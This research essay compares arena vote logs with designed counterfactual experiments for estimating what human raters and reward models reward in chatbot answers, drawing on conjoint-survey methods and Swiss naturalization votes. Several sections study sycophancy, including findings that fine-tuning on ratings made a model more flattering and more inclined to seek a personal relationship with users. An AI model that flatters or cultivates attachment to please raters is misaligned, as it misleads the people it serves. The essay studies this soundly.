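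The test also has a more basic flaw, if it was run as described. It multiplies the difference in one attribute by the difference in another. Suppose that bold text only helps answers with headers, and that answer A has both while B has neither. Both differences are positive, so the product is positive, and A tends to win. Now swap the two answers. Both differences are negative, so the product is still positive, but A tends to lose. Over many battles with random sides, the two cases cancel, and the coefficient is about zero however strongly the attributes interact. So although the ten product terms together significantly improved the fit, this isn't evidence that raters like particular combinations of attributes. The regression in the previous section avoids the problem by multiplying within each response before subtracting.

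Features of the whole battle don't have this problem, because they are the same for both answers. Multiplying the difference in bold text by an indicator for longer conversations gives a valid test of whether the association changes. In Compar:IA it does:

| Attribute | Vote after one user turn | Vote after several |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headers | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
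| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% |

These changes in the odds of winning come from a regression that includes all the measured attributes. The drops for bold text and headers are significant after correction, and the other two are not. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that layout helps readers orient themselves when they know little else about a model, and matters less once they have seen it follow instructions and respond to corrections.

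A more ordinary explanation is that users decide whether to continue, so longer conversations involve different people, questions and answers. The unit of measurement may also matter. The researchers added up the bold phrases in all of a model's messages before the vote, and ten extra phrases spread over four messages may be less noticeable than ten in one. Similarly, one more unit of length is associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomizing both the bold text and the turn at which users are asked to vote.

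The kind of task matters too. The pooled estimate for code blocks was near zero (+0.8%), but the association was positive for coding requests (+13.1%) and negative for writing (−6.1%). The estimates by task are rough because the task labels come from keyword rules that nobody has validated on these data and that leave about a third of prompts unclassified.

### Agreement with the user

Whether raters reward agreement should depend on whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied this in three preference datasets. The model Gemini 3 Flash Preview identified users' claims, judged whether they were valid, and scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly agrees). The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

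| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap depends on the number of ties as well as on raters' preferences. When the two answers differed in agreeability, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena and about 52% in Community Alignment. The difference between datasets is therefore real, but smaller than the figures 8.6 and 1.5 suggest.

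Dividing the comparisons by type of claim shows much larger differences:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. This conclusion is reasonable for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, where the gap shrinks or reverses when the user is wrong about a moral question. It is less convincing for Arena, where the gap is largest in those cases. However, the paper includes any category with more than 100 comparisons. At that size, an Arena gap would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the difference between +14.2 and +23.4 could be noise if the category is small.

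We also can't attribute the contrast between +23.4 and −2.3 to prompts alone, because the raters and the answer pairs differed too. Arena visitors usually compare answers from two different models and pick whichever they like. Community Alignment recruited raters from five countries, who chose among answers from a single model. As the stakes of the claim went from low to high, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

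One likely reason for the Arena result is that the user who made the questionable moral claim also votes on the answers. A researcher could test this by showing the same pairs to the users who wrote the prompts and to people who didn't. If only the prompt writers reward agreement, recruiting outside raters would remove much of the reward for flattery from the training data.

Other attributes besides agreement also vary in their effect between datasets. Movva and colleagues had one model label the same attributes in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Responses with flippant jokes won more often in Arena and on Reddit but less often in HH-RLHF. Training on a mixture of such datasets may produce an average preference that doesn't match any of them.

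### Raters who want different things

Raters can also disagree about the same answers. Movva and colleagues measured this in Community Alignment, which records who cast each vote. They let each person have their own coefficient and assumed that these coefficients follow a normal distribution:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j,\, \tau_j^2)$$

$\beta_{j,a}$ is the coefficient of attribute $j$ for rater $a$, $\beta_j$ is the average over raters, and $\tau_j$ is the standard deviation between them. For prose instead of lists, the average was −0.37 and the standard deviation was 0.42, almost twice that of any other attribute. Most raters prefer lists, but an estimated 18% prefer prose. This estimate is the share of the fitted bell curve that lies above zero, not a count of raters, and it would be different if raters fell into two distinct camps.

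It is hard to count directly how many raters have a given preference, because each rater makes few relevant comparisons. *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* proposes estimating an effect for each respondent, which researchers can then relate to that person's attitudes and behaviour. But a rater who makes ten comparisons in the six-attribute experiment sees only about five that differ in bold text. A rater with no preference would choose the bold version in at least four of those five 19% of the time, and would seem to strongly prefer it. A model like the one Movva and colleagues used separates this noise from real differences between people, while a list of individual estimates does not.

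Researchers more often split the raters into groups and compare the effects. The original analysis of an immigration experiment with 1,407 Americans made 13 such splits, by characteristics such as age, income and party. Each split leaves fewer people per group and adds another chance of a false positive, and a split by age requires a cutoff between "young" and "old". In *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments*, Goplerud, Imai and Pashley (2022) instead fit a model that sorts respondents into a few groups with similar patterns of effects and estimates which characteristics predict membership. One group, with relatively high prejudice, appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries such as Iraq.

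A model of this kind could show whether people who like prose also dislike emoji, and whether they tend to be older or better educated. Movva and colleagues found that the preference for prose varies with age and education. Such a model can't be used on the public Compar:IA data, which have no user identifiers.

Raters who prefer different answers may still see the same attributes in them. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people which of two answers was better overall and which had more of certain attributes. On 21 pairs of answers that had divided a set of model judges, two people picked the same winner only 57.6% of the time but agreed about an attribute 92.8% of the time. When seven people split 5 to 2, 52% of the possible pairs of people agree, so the average pair of answers divided them almost that evenly.

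The researchers conclude that people can see the same qualities and give them different weight. The study can't show how often this happens, because it covers only 55 attribute judgements, including two control cases, and it uses cases chosen for disagreement. Perceptions also differ more for some attributes than for others. When two of the model judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. Some apparent differences in taste may therefore be disagreements about the facts.

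### When the average and the majority disagree

An AMCE combines how many raters prefer an attribute with how strongly they prefer it, so if raters give attributes different weight, a minority who care a lot about an attribute can make its AMCE positive even when most raters slightly dislike it. Political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik raised this objection to conjoint experiments on elections.

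This can happen even though every vote counts once, because raters who care little about bold text usually vote on something else. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer plain text and 40% strongly prefer bold. They compare a bold answer with a plain one, and the answers also differ in many ways unrelated to the bold text.

| Raters | Share of raters | How often formatting decides their vote | Bold answer wins |
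|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer plain | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| Prefer bold | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| All | 100% | – | 57% |

When other attributes also vary, an answer with bold text wins 57% of votes against one without it. If half of all answers have bold text, its average marginal component effect (AMCE) is +7 percentage points. But if the two answers differed only in bold text, formatting would decide every vote, and the bold answer would win only 40%. Two sound experiments with the same raters would therefore find opposite effects.

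The win rate can be used to calculate how small the group that prefers bold text might be. In the extreme case, those who prefer it always vote for it and everyone else is almost indifferent. If $m$ is the share who prefer it and $w$ the bold answer's win rate against plain answers, then

$$w = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 2w - 1$$

A win rate of 55% can occur even if only 10% of raters prefer bold text. Only a win rate above 75%, which corresponds to an AMCE of 25 points, guarantees that most raters prefer it. Few effects in conjoint experiments are that large.

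Defenders of the AMCE reply that it measures how an attribute changes the expected share of votes, which is usually what a candidate in an election wants to know, and that it was never meant to count supporters. The same argument applies to arenas. In the example, a developer who wants to climb the leaderboard should add bold text, but one who wants to please as many users as possible should leave it out or let users choose. It would therefore be wrong to report the +7 as "users prefer bold text".

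Actual reversals may be uncommon, since they require the minority to care much more than the majority. The Community Alignment estimates can't test this because their model assumes a normal distribution. That distribution is symmetric, so the average and the majority always fall on the same side of zero, and the model rules out a reversal regardless of the votes. A model with separate groups, like the one Goplerud and colleagues use, doesn't have this restriction.

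To find out how many people prefer bold text, an experimenter can show each rater several pairs of responses that differ only in bold text. These pairs may exaggerate how much people care about it. Fu and Li (2025) argue in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* that people can attend to only some attributes at a time, so each attribute gets more attention when an experiment shows fewer of them. They predicted that effects would shrink or even reverse as the number of attributes grew, and found support for this in existing experiments and their own. A rater who sees two copies of the same answer, one with bold text, can judge only the bold text, so their vote shows which version they would pick if they had to, but not whether they would notice the difference in ordinary use.

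## Checking one method against the other

A log and an experiment can give different results for the same attribute, and either may be wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two methods for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They built counterfactual pairs for each attribute and had people vote on them. They also looked for the same attributes in 2,500 pairs of unedited responses from the training data of four reward models.

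### Designed pairs and natural pairs

GPT-4o made the designed pairs with RATE, the double-rewriting method. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. Each attribute had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair, with the majority deciding. Most raters came from Prolific, but three of the paper's authors judged the pairs for vagueness.

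| Attribute | Raters chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it | Natural pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | Won 65.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Won 54.4% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Correlation close to the raters' |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often | Correlation close to the raters' |

The percentages for natural pairs include only pairs in which just one response had the attribute. For vagueness, too, the correlation with winning was similar in both kinds of pair. The correlation in the designed pairs averaged −0.12 over the five attributes. This average combines a strong preference for structure with a strong aversion to jargon, so it does not indicate a general mild dislike.

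The most striking disagreement is over jargon, which appears to help a little in the natural pairs but loses about four times out of five in the designed pairs. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the jargon version won 20.9% of the 91 designed pairs with a clear majority, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 30%. Majority voting explains some of it. If every rater had the same chance of choosing the jargon version, a majority figure of 20.9% would correspond to about 29% of single votes. By the same calculation, the 89.5% for structure would correspond to about 80%.

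It also matters who labelled the natural pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices as human, but the pairs come from a collection that mixes sources. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the collection has roughly 80,000 pairs, of which 7,221 come from the human-labelled HelpSteer2 dataset, and it includes four fully synthetic datasets. Models therefore probably made many of the choices. The reward models trained on this collection chose the jargon version in 47.5% of the designed pairs, much closer to the 54.4% in the natural pairs than to the raters' 20.9%. This would be expected if the labellers rejected jargon less often than people do, but the reward models could also have learned to favour jargon because good answers in the training data happened to contain it.

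The variants were also extreme. GPT-4o had to write one version in advanced jargon for a technical audience and the other in words a non-expert would easily understand. In the paper's example, a remark about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis", a term few chatbots would use to answer an everyday question. In the natural pairs, a model only marked whether each response contained jargon. The Skywork collection was meant to cover maths and code, where a technical term is often the right word.

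The results for length contrast more sharply with arena votes, where longer answers tend to win. These raters chose the longer version only a third of the time. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words added little. Longer answers in an arena usually contain more information, so both findings can be right.

The paper's appendix repeats the instruction for removing agreeable language where it should give the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received the repeated instruction, the versions meant to be plain may have kept their lists, which would affect the structure result.

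### Whether isolated attributes are easier to notice

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters notice an attribute more when nothing else differs, whereas in natural pairs it competes with many other differences. This is close to the argument about limited attention that Fu and Li make for conjoint experiments. They model the value of an option as a weighted sum of its attributes, with weights $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ that add up to 1. If an experiment shows only the first $k$ attributes, people divide all their attention among those, and every effect grows by the factor

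$$\delta = \frac{1}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_k}$$

If the attributes in the experiment carry 40% of the weight in real decisions, their effects will be 2.5 times as large in the experiment as in those decisions. This assumes that the remaining weights keep their proportions when the other attributes are left out.

Fu and Li analysed 67 existing experiments on political candidates and found that the effect of a candidate's gender was smaller when the experiment showed more attributes. Those experiments also differed in other ways, so Fu and Li ran their own, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to see 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 attributes. The estimated gender effects were 0.15, 0.10, 0.03, −0.08 and −0.02. In a follow-up that kept the two candidates' attributes close together, the estimates were 0.45, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.27, so they did not decline steadily.

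The model also allows an effect to change sign, because an attribute that differs sharply between two options can draw attention away from the others. Fu and Li looked for such reversals in an experiment on hotel rooms with 4 to 22 attributes. The effects of the view and the internet connection were stable, while those of minor features such as the pillows changed sign. But few of the estimates were statistically significant, and small effects measured with noise often change sign by chance, so the evidence that effects reverse is weaker than the evidence that they shrink in crowded comparisons.

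Amplification can't explain the jargon result. It could turn a mild preference into a strong one, but it couldn't turn a 54.4% win rate into 20.9%. Fu and Li's model allows a reversal, but the labellers and the extreme variants are simpler explanations.

For structure, amplification fits better, but part of the difference that Bharadwaj and colleagues set out to explain comes from their choice of measure. They compared correlations, and a correlation depends on how many pairs differ in the attribute. For an attribute that is either present or absent, with sides assigned at random, it is approximately

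$$r \approx 2\sqrt{d}\,\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs in which only one response has the attribute, and $w$ is how often that response wins. A win rate of 65.5% gives a correlation of 0.31 if every pair differs, as in an experiment, and 0.16 if a quarter of pairs do. The correlation would double without any change in raters' behaviour.

The win rates for structure still differ, at 65.5% in the natural pairs and perhaps 80% of single votes in the designed ones. The reward models can help test whether this difference depends on raters noticing the contrast between two responses, because a reward model scores each response separately. After training on data in which structure won 65.5% of the time, the reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the designed pairs, the same share as the raters.

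A simpler explanation is that even a modest preference can decide the vote when the answers differ in nothing else. Suppose that structure gives an answer a fixed advantage, which wins 80% of votes between otherwise identical answers. If the answers also differ in other ways, and the standard deviation of those differences is about 1.9 times that of the noise in a rater's judgement, the same advantage wins 65.5% of votes (assuming that both follow a normal distribution). Raters may well notice lists more when nothing else differs, but that isn't needed to explain these data.

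### When the judge is a reward model

Reber and colleagues compared RATE with a naive estimate on several leading reward models, so the judges were models rather than people. The naive estimate is the average score of responses that have an attribute minus the average score of those that lack it. The naive estimate was much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

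The RATE paper prints eight randomly chosen forum answers, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM, that show how a gap between the naive and RATE estimates can arise. The four long answers average 0.123 and the four short ones 0.109, so the naive effect of length is 0.014. Applying RATE to the same eight gives 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to estimate either effect well. But when GPT-4o lengthened the short answers and then shortened them again, their average rose from 0.109 to 0.134. GPT-4o had tidied up casual posts that lacked capital letters and clear sentences, and ArmoRM apparently scored the tidier text higher. Some of the apparent penalty for shortness in the original answers may therefore be due to careless writing.

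The choice of estimate can also change how well a bias correction appears to have worked. The company NCSOFT trained a reward model to reduce several biases of an earlier one, including its preference for longer responses. The RATE estimates suggest that this preference fell by less than the naive estimates imply, and that the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

The same model scores all the texts, so the gap can't come from different judges, which makes this comparison cleaner than the one between raters and the Skywork labels. The gap could still come from confounding in the original responses, or from a difference between the length that GPT-4o adds and the length that people write. The naive estimate also compares answers to different questions and controls for nothing, while a style-control regression compares answers to the same prompt and adjusts for the models that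 wrote them. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how wrong a careful analysis of votes would be.

### The Swiss naturalization votes

Researchers who want to test whether choices in an experiment match choices with real consequences need real decisions whose causes they already know. Some Swiss municipalities provided such decisions until 2003 by holding secret ballots on individual citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) estimated how the applicants' attributes had affected those votes. In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities about invented applicants with the same seven attributes.

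The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five designs, which presented applicants singly or in pairs, and in a table or a paragraph. In four designs, respondents accepted or rejected each applicant, and in the fifth they had to choose one of two. They also ran the forced-choice design with students and staff at a university in Zurich. The table shows how far the 21 estimated effects were from those in the real votes, in percentage points. The last column shows the correlation between actual applicants' rejection rates as predicted from the survey and as predicted from the real votes.

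| Design | Average gap | Largest gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Pairs in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| Pairs in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| Pairs in a table, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

An average gap of 2 points is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because most of the real effects were close to zero and a survey that found no effects would have matched many of them. The correlation is a harder test, and the paired table did best on that too. It also reproduced the one large effect in the real votes, a penalty of 15 to 19 points for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia compared with applicants from the Netherlands.

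Having people compare applicants mattered more than making the task look realistic. The single-paragraph design looked most like the leaflet, but its estimates of that penalty were too small to distinguish from zero. Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents paid less attention in that design. 72% of them accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% of those shown pairs in a table, and accepting everyone pulls all the estimated effects towards zero.

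The choice of respondents mattered more than any feature of the design. With the same forced-choice questions, the university sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants and a 10-point penalty for Germans. A researcher who wants to know what arena users reward should therefore take care to recruit raters who resemble those users, however good the variants are.

The forced choice is the design closest to a pairwise vote. It estimated the penalty for origin accurately but greatly overstated the advantage of long residence in Switzerland. The surveys also did not predict overall outcomes well. The paired table implied that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37%. An experiment may therefore recover the effect of an attribute without predicting how often a response will win.

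The study worked because the leaflet told voters only a few facts, and the researchers could include all of them in the regression. Fu and Li give this as a main reason the survey and the real votes agreed, since people weighed the same attributes in both. An arena log also contains everything the rater read, but no list of attributes covers a whole answer, so the log can't serve as a benchmark for an experiment as the Swiss votes did.

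### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When a log and an experiment give different estimates for chatbot answers, the useful response is to change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Different averages | Convert both estimates to the same quantity, such as the win rate of single votes against typical rivals, with the same mix of other attributes |
| Different raters | Have the experiment's raters vote on unedited pairs from the log |
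| Different prompts | Repeat the experiment on a random sample of the log's prompts |
| Exaggerated variants | Repeat it with the attribute as strong as it usually is in the log |
| Confounding | Remove the attribute from responses in the log, keep their original rivals, and collect new votes |
| Isolation | Show the same variant against its twin and against an ordinary rival |

Converting the estimates comes first because it needs no new votes. It may resolve the disagreement, for example when one study reports majority verdicts and the other reports single votes. The checks on raters and confounding work well together. Suppose that in a log, answers with an opening compliment win 60% of battles against answers without one. New raters see the same unedited pairs and choose the answer with the compliment 58% of the time. Other raters from the same pool see the pairs with the compliment deleted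 and choose the answer that had contained it 55% of the time.

Of the 10 points above an even split, changing the raters accounts for 2 and the compliment for 3. The other 5 come from other qualities of the answers that contained compliments. An experiment that found a 3-point effect would therefore be consistent with the log, despite the apparent gap between 3 and 10 points. Detecting a 3-point difference reliably takes about 4,300 votes on each version of the pairs, or about $5,200 in total at 60 cents a vote.

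For an attribute such as jargon, which takes rewriting to remove, the researcher can compare the two RATE rewrites against the same rival instead.

### Choosing a method and combining the two

The choice of method depends on what the estimate is for. A developer who wants to predict what a reward model will learn from a set of votes should start with those votes, because the model can learn any attribute that predicts the winner, whether or not that attribute caused the vote. Adjusting for confounders may remove the pattern that the model will learn.

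In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on ratings from the PRISM dataset. They then invited 530 of the original raters back after two years to talk to it and to other models without knowing which was which. The fine-tuned model's first replies were 71 characters longer than those of models without this training. GPT-5.4, as the grader, also scored it higher for sycophancy (by 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 10) and for seeking a personal relationship with the user (by 0.63).

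The participants rated conversations higher when they had more of these traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. But Kirk and colleagues randomized the order of the models, not the traits, so a reply that the grader called sycophantic may also have shown a better understanding of the user. The study is good evidence of what the training changed but weaker evidence of what people rewarded. To test whether people rewarded flattery, the researchers could have removed it from a random half of the replies.

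A simple association in the log isn't enough even to predict what a reward model will prefer. In the Skywork data, length had about the same correlation with winning as it had among raters. Those raters mostly rejected the longer version, yet the reward models trained on these data preferred it 60.1% of the time. Designed pairs are a cheap way to test a trained reward model, since there are no raters to pay.

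A researcher needs designed pairs and votes from people to claim that raters reward an attribute, and a developer needs the same evidence before trying to train that attribute out of a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added 500 to 1,000 training examples per attribute, most of them pairs in which the response with the attribute lost. The reward models then chose the jargon version about 26 points less often and the vague version about 30 points less often, which brought them closer to the raters. The models had already chosen structured answers as often as people did, so they needed no correction there, but the same training cut that rate by about 10 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

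The two methods are most useful in sequence, with the log supplying candidates and the experiment testing them:

1. Divide the log by prompt. Search for attributes in one part and keep the other for the experiment, so that an accident of the first set of prompts can't confirm itself.
2. Choose a few candidates and write down the expected direction of each effect before collecting votes.
3. Make variants on the held-out prompts, at the strength found in the log, and have people check them.
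4. Collect votes from raters who resemble the log's users, with each variant facing both its twin and an ordinary rival.
5. Reweight the results to the log's mix of attributes and prompts, then compare them with the log's own estimate.

If raters explained their votes, their explanations can help with the choice in step 2. Movva and colleagues had a model compare written reasons from Community Alignment with the features their method had found in the same pairs. At least one of the roughly four active features matched the rater's reason in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. People don't always know why they voted as they did, so a match doesn't prove that the feature caused the vote. With a limited budget, it is still better to test a candidate that raters often mention than one that nobody mentions, unless the unmentioned one is something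 like length, which may sway raters without their noticing.

With ordinary rivals in step 4, the experiment needs more ratings, because the other differences between the answers dilute the effect. But the researcher can compare the resulting estimate with the log's. With twins alone, a 60% win rate might correspond to 53% in an arena, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the 7-point gap came from confounding or from the other differences between arena answers.
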